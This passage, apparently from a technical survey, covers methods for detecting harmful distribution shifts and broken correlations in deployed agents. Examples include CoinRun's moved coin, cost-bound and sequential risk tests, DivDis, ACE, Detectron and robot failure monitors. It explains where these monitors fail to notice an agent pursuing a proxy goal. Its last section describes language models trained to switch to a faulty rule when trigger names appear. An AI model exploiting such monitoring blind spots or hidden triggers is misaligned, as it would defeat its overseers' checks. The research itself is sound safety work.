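| Faux | Novel in the observation or the agent but not in the world | Noise from the camera |
| Ignored | Novel in the world or the observation but not in the agent | A new writer whom the system takes for a known one |
| Managed | Novel in the world, with minimal regret | A new language in familiar letters |
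| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret clearly disagree | A stain that the system keeps reading as a character |

The types overlap. An agent may ignore a novelty and still perform well, in which case the novelty is both ignored and managed.

*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues, 2022) repeats the formal definition of "nuisance" but uses the word more loosely, for any novelty irrelevant to the task, such as a dancer's shirt in a colour absent from training. If the system still recognizes the dancing, the shirt would fall under "managed" in the table.

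### The coin and the background

The moved coin is a world novelty if $D_w$ compares the coin's position with the wall's, which puts the level far from every training level, but not if $D_w$ compares only the kinds of object in a level. If $D_w$ and $D_o$ both take account of position, a frame that shows the coin away from the wall is an observation novelty too. An agent without a detector has no state for unfamiliar inputs, so it ignores the novelty. When the agent runs past the coin, both regrets are high, because a competent player looking at the same frame would have taken it.

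Once the agent has passed the coin and can see neither it nor the wall, the novelty can be imperceptible. World regret is still high if the agent keeps going right, but observation regret is low because nothing in the frame gives the agent a reason to turn back. The two regrets now differ, so the moved coin has become a nuisance novelty within the same level.

A new background that the agent can cope with is a managed novelty. If the agent's detector flags the background, the novelty is also unanimous.

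These categories can be applied only once a change's effects are known, and they do not tell an engineer how to detect the change. Prijatelj and colleagues also stress in their handwriting study that each field needs its own measures of dissimilarity and regret, so the framework provides the form of the definitions but leaves the difficult choice of measures open.

### Gravity and a sideways force

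Boult and colleagues tested the distinction on CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. At every step the agent pushes the cart left or right, and it fails if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves too far from the centre. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but not gravity, the strength of its own push or any sideways force on the cart.

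Their agent simulates both possible pushes and picks the one that should leave the pole closer to upright. The agent never updates the simulation's values for gravity and the forces, so the researchers could change the real values and see how much harm the wrong assumptions did.

To measure dissimilarity, they started the old and new worlds from the same observed state, applied the same action and took the squared difference between the next observed states. They averaged this over the states the agent met in the new world. The result is roughly the error an agent would make if it predicted the new world while expecting the old one. The distance between the two worlds' lists of physical values would have depended on the units and ignored how much each value affects the pole.

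Dissimilarity grew steadily as the researchers changed either the push or the sideways force. But changes in gravity, pole length and push strength did not reduce performance until they reached physical limits, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it tipped the pole over at once. A sideways force reduced performance more the further it was from the value that the agent assumed.

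The researchers explain that a sideways force changes which way the agent should push. If the cart is blown to the right, the agent should probably push left. Stronger gravity makes the pole fall faster, but the agent should usually still push towards the side on which the pole is falling. An alarm based on prediction error would respond to both changes, though only the sideways force calls for a different action.

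CartPole is a very simple task, and a near-optimal agent with only two actions may tolerate wrong assumptions better than most systems. The result still shows that dissimilarity and regret can diverge even when the dissimilarity measure is designed for the task.

Regret also misses novelties that make failure unavoidable. When the sideways force exceeds the strength of the agent's push, the pole falls whatever the agent does. Even the best action fails, so regret is zero and the definition counts this as a managed novelty, though someone responsible for the cart would still want an alarm.

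### Cost above a guaranteed bound

Farid and colleagues use cost instead of regret, so their detector can respond to a hopeless situation as well as to a mistake. In their robot experiments, an environment $E$ is everything external to the robot in one episode, such as a room full of obstacles or an object to grasp. A policy $\pi$, the robot's rule for choosing actions, incurs a cost $C_E(\pi)$ between 0 and 1 over the episode. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training distribution of environments and $\mathcal{D}'$ the distribution in use. The new environments count as OOD only if

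$$\mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{D}'}\, C_E(\pi) > \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{D}}\, C_E(\pi).$$

A new distribution, however strange it looks, counts as in-distribution if the policy's expected cost on it is no higher than on the training distribution. This departs from the usual meaning of OOD and makes the classification depend on the policy.

Nobody knows either expectation exactly. The detector therefore works in three steps:

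1. Train the policy in a way that gives an upper bound $\bar{C}$ on its expected cost in training environments.
2. Run the policy in $n$ new environments and compute its mean cost $\hat{C}$.
3. Raise an alarm if $\hat{C}$ is so far above $\bar{C}$ that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a policy can do on average than it did on its training examples. The engineer starts with a distribution $P_0$ over policies, chosen before seeing the training data. Training turns it into a new distribution $P$, from which the engineer draws one policy. For $m$ training environments with a mean cost of $C_S$, the bound is

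$$\bar{C} = C_S + \sqrt{\frac{D_2(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{m}\,/\,(\delta/2)^3\big)}{2m}}.$$

The term $D_2$ measures how far training has moved $P$ from $P_0$. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training environments and policy. With 100,000 environments and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is about 0.011 if $P$ and $P_0$ are identical, and it grows as they move apart. Training minimizes the whole expression, because a loose bound would make the detector insensitive.

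Let $\tau = \max(\hat{C} - \bar{C}, 0)$ be the excess of the observed mean over the bound. The p-value is the probability of a mean cost at least as high as $\hat{C}$ if the true expected cost is no higher than in training. Provided the training bound holds,

$$p \le \exp(-2n\tau^2).$$

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded, independent quantities strays from its expected value. The detector raises an alarm when the right-hand side falls below a preset level, such as 0.05.

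Farid and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts a margin for chance from the observed excess:

$$\Delta = \hat{C} - \bar{C} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}.$$

It raises an alarm if $\Delta > 0$, and its false alarm rate is at most $\delta + \delta'$. Both versions can also declare the new environments in-distribution if the observed cost is far enough below a lower bound on the training cost. Otherwise they return "unknown".

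### Twelve levels with a moved coin

Suppose that a missed coin costs 1 and a collected coin costs 0, and that training has given an upper bound of 0.05 on the agent's expected cost. The standard agent in *CoinRun* missed the moved coin in about 41% of levels. If the observed mean cost is 0.41, the excess is $\tau = 0.36$, and the detector needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 0.36^2} \approx 11.6$$

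levels to bring the p-value below 0.05. At 11 levels the bound on it is 0.058, and at 12 levels it is 0.045. The version with the margin needs 13 levels if $\delta = 0.01$ and $\delta' = 0.04$.

By then the agent will have missed about five coins. The detector needs no information about walls, coins or pixels, so its output would be the same if the coin were invisible. A new background also does not affect the output as long as the agent keeps collecting coins.

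Twelve levels are enough only if the observed mean is close to 0.41. The alarm requires at least five misses in 12 levels, so an agent with a true miss rate of 41% would trigger it in about 59% of batches of 12. With 30 levels, this rises to about 92%.

Part of this delay comes from using an inequality that covers every cost between 0 and 1. When each level is either a hit or a miss, we can calculate the binomial probability exactly. If the true miss rate were 5%, three or more misses in 12 levels would occur only 2% of the time, so three misses would justify an alarm. The same agent would miss at least three levels in about 93% of batches.

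Small increases in cost take far longer to detect, because $n$ grows with $1/\tau^2$. If the observed mean were 0.10, the excess would be 0.05 and the detector would need 600 levels.

### Mugs, bowls and wind

Farid and colleagues first trained a robot arm to pick up mugs. A grasp had a cost of 0 if the arm lifted the mug by 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise. The upper bound on the expected cost was 0.1. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, both versions of the detector raised an alarm after four trials in simulation and three on a real arm. New mugs from the training distribution did not trigger an alarm.

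They also placed the mugs over wider and wider areas. On the real arm, the detectors raised an alarm only when the range of positions reached 0.5 metres, although smaller ranges also went beyond the training positions. This matches the aim of reporting a change only once it causes enough failures.

In the other task, a drone had to fly past obstacles. Its policy took a depth image, which records how far away things are, and selected one of several prerecorded manoeuvres. The cost depended on the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle, $d_{min}$:

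$$C = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_{min}}{d_{thresh}}\right).$$

With $d_{thresh} = 500$ mm, a drone that came within 250 mm of an obstacle incurred a cost of 0.5, and one that stayed more than 500 mm away incurred none.

The researchers then simulated a new type of layout with four randomly placed obstacles. It was no harder than the training layouts, and the drone's expected cost was 0.02 lower. They compared their detector with maximum softmax probability and Max-Logit, both computed from the policy's scores for the possible manoeuvres. Each test set contained 10 environments.

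| Detector | Test sets flagged |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 100% |
| Max-Logit | 98.6% |
| Cost above the bound | 0.1% |

Almost every alarm from the two confidence scores was false by Farid and colleagues' definition. But the scores were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and these layouts were unfamiliar, so the comparison mainly measures how much the two aims differ. The scores also exceeded the intended 5% false alarm rate on new environments from the training distribution, which is a fault under either definition.

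The confidence scores were better at detecting small increases in cost. They flagged a larger share of test sets from slightly harder layouts, for which the cost-based detectors often returned "unknown". A cost-based detector also raised no alarm over ten flights of a real drone through layouts with narrower gaps, because the bound on the p-value fell only to 0.19.

The cost-based detectors had a clear advantage when the researchers aimed a fan at the real drone, with wind speeds of up to about 5 metres per second. The depth images didn't show the wind, so the policy's inputs and outputs didn't reveal it. But the drone flew closer to the obstacles, and both cost-based detectors raised an alarm at the highest wind speed. In Boult and colleagues' terms, the wind was imperceptible through the depth sensor but still raised the cost.

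### Tests that run continuously

Farid and colleagues' test is for a batch of fixed size. If someone watching the agent play recomputes the p-value after every level and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, the overall false alarm rate can exceed 5%, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate the problem with a stream of random zeros and ones. They computed a conventional lower bound on the mean that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met this error rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. Dividing the permitted error among the checks restores the guarantee but makes the test slow to detect real changes.

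They propose a test that remains valid however often one looks at it. It applies to any model with a bounded loss, provided that at least some correct labels arrive, even if they arrive late. Risk here means expected loss. Let $R_S$ be the risk on the original data, $R_T$ the risk in use and $\varepsilon$ the increase that the user is willing to tolerate. The test looks for evidence that

$$R_T > R_S + \varepsilon.$$

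Before deployment, the user computes an upper confidence bound $U$ on $R_S$ from held-out data. After each new label, the test updates a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on $R_T$ and raises an alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$. The lower bounds are loose enough to hold at all times simultaneously, so if the shift is benign, the probability of any alarm is at most $\delta$, however long monitoring continues.

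Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend more on whether a shift is harmful than on whether it is in the covariates or the labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers monitoring automated risk decisions, gives a practical reason for this view: a benign shift should not trigger an expensive intervention.

In one experiment, they trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits altered in harmless and harmful ways, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digits was the only change that consistently did serious harm, although to a person it seems the mildest of those they tried. A shift in position is also the most damaging change for the CoinRun agent. In another experiment, with images in three densities of fog, only the thickest fog consistently caused an alarm.

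Podkopaev and Ramdas also compared their test with conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence against the hypothesis that all the data come from one distribution. The martingales behaved similarly under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. They also failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first observation, because the distribution didn't change after that. They would have the same difficulty with a coin that had been in random places ever since deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas' test compares the loss with its level before deployment, so it can detect a change that happened before monitoring began.

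If the distribution keeps changing, $R_T$ becomes a running average over everything since deployment, and a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose an agent misses 2% of coins in its first 1,000 levels, after which every coin is in a random place and it misses 41%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the true running average doesn't exceed 7% until 148 levels after the change, when the agent has missed about 60 more coins. The test then needs more levels to rule out chance. Starting a fresh test at every time step shortens the delay but weakens the guarantee, which then limits the average frequency of false alarms rather than the probability that one ever occurs.

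### Betting on the next loss

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the expected loss at each step stays below a fixed limit $\varepsilon$. They imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the loss $z_i$ at step $i$ will exceed the limit. After $t$ steps the gambler's wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \big(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

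where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. The test raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\delta$.

In the coin game, let the limit be 5% and $\lambda = 2$ throughout. Each missed coin multiplies the wealth by $1 + 2 \times 0.95 = 2.9$, and each collected coin multiplies it by $1 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.9$. If the agent misses exactly 5% of coins, the average multiplier is

$$0.05 \times 2.9 + 0.95 \times 0.9 = 1,$$

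so the gambler gains nothing on average. For $\delta = 0.05$, the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20, and the probability of ever reaching it is at most 5% if the limit holds. Five collected coins and three misses bring the wealth to 14.4, and a fourth miss brings it to 41.8.

With a constant bet, a long run of successes would shrink the gambler's wealth to almost nothing, and the gambler would need many misses to recover. The method lets the bet $\lambda_i$ vary, as long as it depends only on past losses, so a good betting strategy can reduce this problem.

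Timans and colleagues also use the test to monitor outlier detectors. They give each candidate threshold its own gambler and discard the thresholds whose losses exceed the limit. If every threshold eventually fails, the model itself probably needs updating. The false alarm guarantee covers each threshold separately, so it doesn't hold for a user who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

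### Using fewer labels

Labels are often expensive, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement them with guesses from another model. Their estimate of the risk, in its simplest form, is

$$\hat{R} = \text{guessed loss on unlabelled data} + (\text{true loss} - \text{guessed loss}) \text{ on labelled data}.$$

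Suppose an automatic judge reviews recordings of the coin game and flags misses in 20% of levels. On a smaller sample that a person has also checked, the judge flags 18%, but the true figure is 38%. The corrected estimate of the miss rate is 20% + 38% − 18% = 40%. This correction removes the judge's bias, so the guarantee against false alarms doesn't require an accurate judge. A more accurate judge makes the estimate less variable and the alarm earlier.

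The researchers compared this method with Podkopaev and Ramdas' test, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples at each time step. One experiment gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the other gave a language model harder questions.

| | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with added guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Harder questions | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

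The added guesses shortened the delay by about 20% on the pictures and 12% on the questions. Both tests were still slow, even though the researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%.

The experiment on the pictures also included a test from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) that uses no labels after deployment. The test raised no alarm. Such tests need assumptions about how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and these are hard to check after a shift. An agent that confidently runs past a coin it was meant to collect would violate them.

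### Losses that somebody can measure

Tests that use observed losses or true labels can respond only after the system has done badly. That may be acceptable when the failures are five missed coins, but not when they are five collisions between a drone and a person. Averaging also treats losses as interchangeable, so these tests suit failures that are frequent and reversible. They are little use against a failure that must not happen even once, unless the episodes take place in a supervised trial where mistakes do little harm.

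An average can also conceal a change that is rare. Suppose that the agent misses 2% of coins on ordinary levels and 41% on levels with a moved coin, but only one level in 50 has a moved coin. The expected cost is

$$0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.41 \approx 0.028,$$

which is below the assumed bound of 0.05. More levels will not help, because the expected cost is within the bound. A separate average for levels with moved coins would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to think of separating them.

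The loss must also measure the intended goal. If an engineer recorded whether the agent reached the end of the level instead of whether it collected the coin, the agent would appear to do as well with moved coins as it did in training, and no test on that loss would detect the problem. Careful statistics cannot fix this, because the loss would measure the same proxy that the agent pursues.

Farid and colleagues consider it fairly mild to assume that a robot can measure its own cost after an episode. This is reasonable for their tasks, where a depth sensor can measure the distance to an obstacle and a camera or force sensor can detect whether a grasp succeeded. It is less reasonable when the intended result is hard to observe or takes years to appear, as with many medical decisions. Timans and colleagues assume that the correct label arrives after every decision. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow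 it to arrive late, though this also delays the alarm.

Farid and colleagues suggest basing future detectors on predicted costs, so that a robot would not have to fail before the detector responds. The predictions would have to remain accurate in the new environment, which their present method does not require.

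## Detecting a broken correlation before it causes a loss

A detector based on predicted costs, as Farid and colleagues suggest, could in principle raise an alarm before the CoinRun agent passes the coin. But the cost predictor has to be trained, and in the ordinary training levels the coin is always beside the end wall. The predictor could therefore fit those levels perfectly either by predicting a cost whenever the agent misses the coin or by predicting one whenever it misses the wall.

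### What the training data leave open

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe this ambiguity formally. Let $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ be the expected error of a function $f$ on inputs from the training distribution $p$. The functions that do well there form the set

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{\, f : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, any two functions in this set give almost the same answers on inputs from $p$, so no number of held-out inputs from $p$ can separate them. In CoinRun, the coin rule and the wall rule both belong to the set even at $\varepsilon = 0$.

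The same reasoning limits any detector computed only from an agent and its training data. Suppose two designers train agents on identical levels. One wants the agent to collect the coin, while the other wants it to reach the end of the level and regards the coin as decoration. They reward the agent at the same moments, so with the same random starting values they get the same agent, and any such detector is also the same for both. When the coin moves, the designer who wanted the coin needs an alarm and the other doesn't, so the detector must be wrong for one of them.

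A detector could suit a designer who wants the coin by flagging every case where features that used to occur together appear separately. But $k$ features that always occur together form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and any of these pairs might separate. If 20 features mark the end of every training level, they form $20 \times 19/2 = 190$ pairs, and only the pair of coin and wall matters when the designer wants the coin and the agent follows the wall.

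A feature that separates from the other 19 breaks 19 correlated pairs at once. Suppose each feature does this independently in 1% of levels. At least one feature then separates in $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18.2\%$ of levels, but the coin or the wall does so in only $1 - 0.99^2 \approx 2.0\%$. Over 10,000 levels, a detector that flags every level with a separation raises about 1,820 alarms, of which about 200 are useful because they involve the coin or the wall. The useful share falls as the number of features $k$ grows, roughly as $2/k$ while separations are rare.

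Knowing that the coin is the goal doesn't by itself reduce the number of alarms, because any stray feature's correlation with the coin also breaks. The engineer must also know which feature the agent follows, or be able to see that its behaviour no longer serves the goal. Some of this information has to come from outside the original levels.

### The agent's own estimate of success

The most convenient source of a prediction is the agent's critic, which already estimates the remaining reward at every step. A monitor could raise an alarm when this estimate, $V(s)$, is low or falling. However, the critic learned from the same ambiguous rewards as the rest of the agent. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1, training adjusts the critic to reduce the size of the error

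$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

In levels with the coin at the end, a critic that values the wall can make this error as small as a critic that values the coin can.

Suppose the critic has learned to assign high value to reaching the wall. When the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level, the critic's estimate rises because the agent is getting closer to the wall, so the monitor raises no alarm. The error first shows at the wall, where the estimate is high but no reward arrives, and by then the agent has already passed the coin.

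This is an argument, not an experimental result, but a finding by Langosco and colleagues supports its main assumption. Their critic's average estimate depended on the wall and had no discernible dependence on the coin. Trinh and colleagues partly blame the training algorithm for their agent's neglect of the coin, and conclude that a strategy for asking for help has to suit that algorithm.

A monitor that measures progress could learn a proxy in the same way. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate a robot's progress from its internal representations using linear probes, simple predictors trained on demonstrations of the task. In CoinRun, the distance to the wall would be an excellent measure of progress on every training level. A probe that had learned to use this distance would show the agent on schedule even as it passed the coin. The robot model starts from a network pretrained on images and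 text, so its representations probably distinguish more objects than a CoinRun agent's do, but a probe could still rely on the wrong object.

### Several goals that fit the same data

An engineer could use several predictors that fit the training data but rely on different features, and flag the inputs on which they disagree. Ordinary ensembles often lack this variety because separately trained networks tend to rely on the same simple features. DivDis, a method by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains directly for variety.

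DivDis uses one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head $f_i$ learns to classify the labelled training images. The heads also receive unlabelled images from the new environment, and training pushes their answers on these towards statistical independence. The quantity to minimize is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{xent}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{L}_{MI}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{reg}(f_i).$$

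$\mathcal{L}_{xent}$ is the usual classification loss on the training images. $\mathcal{L}_{MI}$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the new images, which is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ discourages a head from giving every new image the same label.

Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, while the new images show all four combinations equally often. On the new images, the predictions of a head that recognizes animals and one that recognizes backgrounds have a mutual information of 0. Two heads that both recognize backgrounds have a mutual information of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A background head and a head that always predicts the opposite label on the new images also have a mutual information of $\ln 2$, even though they never agree there. Penalizing mutual information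 therefore avoids rewarding a head that merely reverses another head's predictions.

Someone must then choose a head. Lee and colleagues rank the new images by how much the heads disagree,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

and request labels for the images at the top of the list. They tested the method on a version of the Waterbirds pictures in which every training bird stood against the matching background. With two heads and 16 labels, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Applying the same selection step to the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, which suggests that neither of its members had learned to recognize the birds properly.

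A person can sometimes choose the right head without any labels from the new environment. In another test, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a car or truck, and in training the digit always matched the vehicle. For one training image, a map of the pixels behind each head's answer showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the vehicle was the intended feature could have chosen the right head from that map.

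The method has weaknesses even as a way to train classifiers. On a portrait dataset with a partial correlation, its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when its settings were tuned with group labels, but only 40.6% without them.

The ranking formula could serve as a detector score, but Lee and colleagues use it only to decide which images to label. As an alarm, it would come too late for the first moved coin, because the heads need unlabelled images from the new environment before they can diverge usefully. With 20 coinciding features, it might also need up to 20 heads to cover the possible goals, and flagging every disagreement among them would bring back the false alarms. Training on the new images limits this problem, because it doesn't push the heads to diverge over features that still go together.

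*CoinRun* uses an algorithm called ACE to apply a similar idea to the moved coin. The researchers first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. ACE learned to distinguish rewarded from unrewarded situations on levels like these. It then received images from the first 50 time steps of 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin.

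A person could look at an example of a high-scoring situation under each candidate and choose the intended one, which takes one bit of information. The agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version received no human choice and maximized the average of both functions. For comparison, the researchers also tested a baseline that cycled at random among three moves to the right. They tested agents on 50,000 levels:

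| Agent | Levels in which it got the moved coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent's lead of 3.63 points over random moves may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. ACE leads random moves by 16.20 points, which the researchers describe as more than a fourfold improvement. The improvement is smaller when measured by missed coins, which fell from 40.9% to 28.3%. In one level, ACE went back for a coin while the standard agent stayed at the end wall, which is better evidence that ACE's goal had changed.

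ACE is proprietary, and two of the paper's five authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, work at Aligned AI, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The paper doesn't explain how ACE finds its candidate functions, which makes the experiment hard to repeat. An independent replication would make the result much more convincing.

The researchers did not test ACE as an alarm, and a direct comparison of its two reward functions would usually give a late one. The functions differ when the agent touches a coin away from the wall, or reaches the wall without the coin, but not while it is approaching the coin. An earlier warning would have to compare the actions that each goal recommends. Let $Q_i(x, a)$ be the reward that the agent can expect under goal $i$ after taking action $a$. If the agent is about to take action $a$, a suitable score would be

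$$s(x) = \max_i \left[ \max_{a'} Q_i(x, a') - Q_i(x, a) \right].$$

This score is the largest loss that the action would cause under any goal not yet ruled out. Suppose the agent is about to run under a ledge with a coin on it. Running loses no reward if the goal is the wall, but if the goal is the coin it reduces the expected reward from 9 to 2, so the score is 7. A new background adds nothing to the score if running is still the best action under both goals. The score is hard to compute because the engineer needs accurate values of $Q_i$ for moved coins, which requires practice on such levels or a good simulation of them.

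### Training models to disagree on new inputs

One can also test a batch of new, unlabeled inputs for harmful changes. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, do this with the Detectron method. They train new classifiers to agree with the original one on its training data and to disagree with it on the batch. If a new classifier can do both easily, the training data don't determine how the batch should be classified.

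For a classifier with $N$ classes, suppose that the original model $f$ labels a new input $x$ and that the new classifier gives class $c$ the probability $\hat{y}_c$. The loss on $x$ is

$$\tilde{\ell} = -\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log \hat{y}_c.$$

The disagreement loss is lowest when the new classifier gives the original answer no probability and divides the probability evenly among the other classes. This loss has a weight of $1/(|Q|+1)$, where $|Q|$ is the number of inputs in the batch. For a batch of 20, disagreeing on every input is worth $20/21$ of a point, less than one correct answer on the training data. The new classifier should therefore disagree only where this doesn't harm its accuracy on familiar inputs.

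The test has three steps:

1. Train up to five new classifiers, each of which tries to disagree only on inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with the original. Record the share of the batch on which any of them disagrees.
2. Repeat this with about 100 batches of fresh familiar inputs, to find out how much disagreement occurs without a shift.
3. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch exceeds 95% of those for the familiar batches.

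The familiar batches can be processed before deployment. A variant replaces the share with the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction. The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that this variant detected, with the best competing result in brackets.

| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes | 35 (33) | 56 (52) | 92 (74) |
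| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97 (42) | 100 (62) | 100 (89) |
| Heart patients from other health systems | 45 (15) | 88 (51) | 100 (98) |

The classifiers often first learned to disagree on inputs that the original classifier had misclassified. Accuracy rose on the remaining inputs.

In the coin game, the Detectron could react to moved coins without labels showing which coins the agent had missed. Suppose a classifier has learned from training frames to predict whether the agent has succeeded, and it relies on the wall. A new classifier could match it in training by relying on the coin, then disagree with it on every frame that shows the agent at the wall without the coin. Such frames occur only after the agent has run past the coin, so the Detectron would raise an alarm only after the first misses. A new background would cause less disagreement if every classifier that fitted the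 training data handled it the same way.

But the alarm would sound for both designers in the earlier example, including the one who wanted the agent to reach the end. It would also sound if any other pair of features stopped coinciding in a way that let the classifiers disagree. "Harmful" in this test means that the training data no longer guarantee the answer, and the original answer may still be right. The table's three comparisons don't measure how often the alarm sounds when the original answer is still right, because all three shifts reduced accuracy and the researchers set the 5% false alarm rate on unshifted data.

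The Detectron also has to train several models for each new batch, which is slow for an agent that will pass the coin in a few steps. Ginsberg and colleagues note that their method covers only classification and may miss harmful shifts if the original model comes from an underspecified class of functions.

### Predicting a robot's failures

Recent robot monitors are designed to predict failure during a single run. Some are trained only on successful runs, while others also need failed ones. Failed runs carry information about the goal because someone has judged each run by its outcome.

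| Monitor | What it uses | Needs failed runs for training |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Progress decoded from the robot model | No |
| FAIL-Detect | Observations, planned actions or both | No |
| SAFE | The robot model's internal features | Yes |
| ActProbe | Planned actions | Yes |

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect on the assumption that failures look unlike successful runs. Their most consistent score uses a network that turns familiar observations into approximately Gaussian noise. An observation counts as strange if the network's output $Z$ has a large squared length, $\lVert Z \rVert^2$. They fit the threshold to successful runs and let it vary during a run.

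With the best of the available scores, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes accepted, so guessing gives 50%. An engineer might not know in advance which score would be best for a task.

False alarms became a serious problem when the researchers changed the starting conditions on the real robots. In one task, they crumpled the towel that the robot had to fold and put a blue spatula next to it. In another, they gave the robot a green towel to wipe up a spill, although it had trained with white and grey ones. Most methods did worse with thresholds from the original conditions, and some flagged nearly all the successful runs. Xu and colleagues argue that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have been flagged. Thresholds based on successful runs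 in the new conditions helped, but setting them requires first noticing the change and collecting those runs.

*SAFE* (2025) argues against treating every unseen scenario as a failure, because a general-purpose robot will often receive new tasks. Its detector learns from successful and failed runs, each with one label for its outcome. The researchers found that the robot model's features moved into a similar region during failures on different tasks. In simulation, the better version of their detector averaged an AUROC of 78.0% on tasks it was not trained on, compared with 73.9% for the best alternative.

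Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, argue that internal features mix the appearance of a scene with the robot's behaviour, so a detector can become too dependent on its training tasks. Their detector uses two numbers computed from the robot's planned movements: how much each new plan differs from the previous one where they overlap, and how large the planned movements are. Using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe averaged an AUROC of 73.8% on unseen tasks across four combinations of robot model and simulator. The same version of SAFE averaged 64.8%.

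The moved coin would probably be harder for ActProbe to detect than these failures. An agent that runs confidently past a coin doesn't keep changing its plan or make large corrections, so its actions would look like those in a successful run. SAFE might do better, because in two of its examples the detector raised an alarm when a robot missed an object but continued with the placing motion. This resembles an agent that carries on without the coin, though SAFE's training data may well have included missed grasps.

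In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end, so an agent fails only by hitting an enemy or an obstacle, or by running out of time. A failure predictor trained on those levels would learn to recognize collisions and delays, but nothing in its training would lead it to classify a safe run to the end as a failure when the coin is elsewhere. Anyone who had recordings of the agent missing moved coins could add them to the predictor's training data, but could also use the same levels to retrain the agent.

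### An unusual route to an answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it on the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 other names, such as Bob.

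The detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used hard questions and new names of both kinds, and the detectors had to flag the prompts that triggered the faulty rule. Some detectors measured how far the model's activations were from those on the easy questions. Others estimated how much the answer would change if parts of the network had different activations, and looked for unusual patterns in these effects.

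| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| Multiplication | 88.6 | 92.1 |
| City populations | 90.9 | 49.4 |
| Sentiment | 48.8 | 52.8 |

These are AUROC percentages averaged over many detectors. The population task had an additional shift, because the correct answer was always "true" in the easy examples and never in the hard ones. The sentiment task had no such shift to explain its result, and Llama had clearly learned the faulty rule there. No detector worked on every task and model. Earlier versions of these tasks used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder on most of the tasks, so some of the earlier success probably came from recognizing the name.

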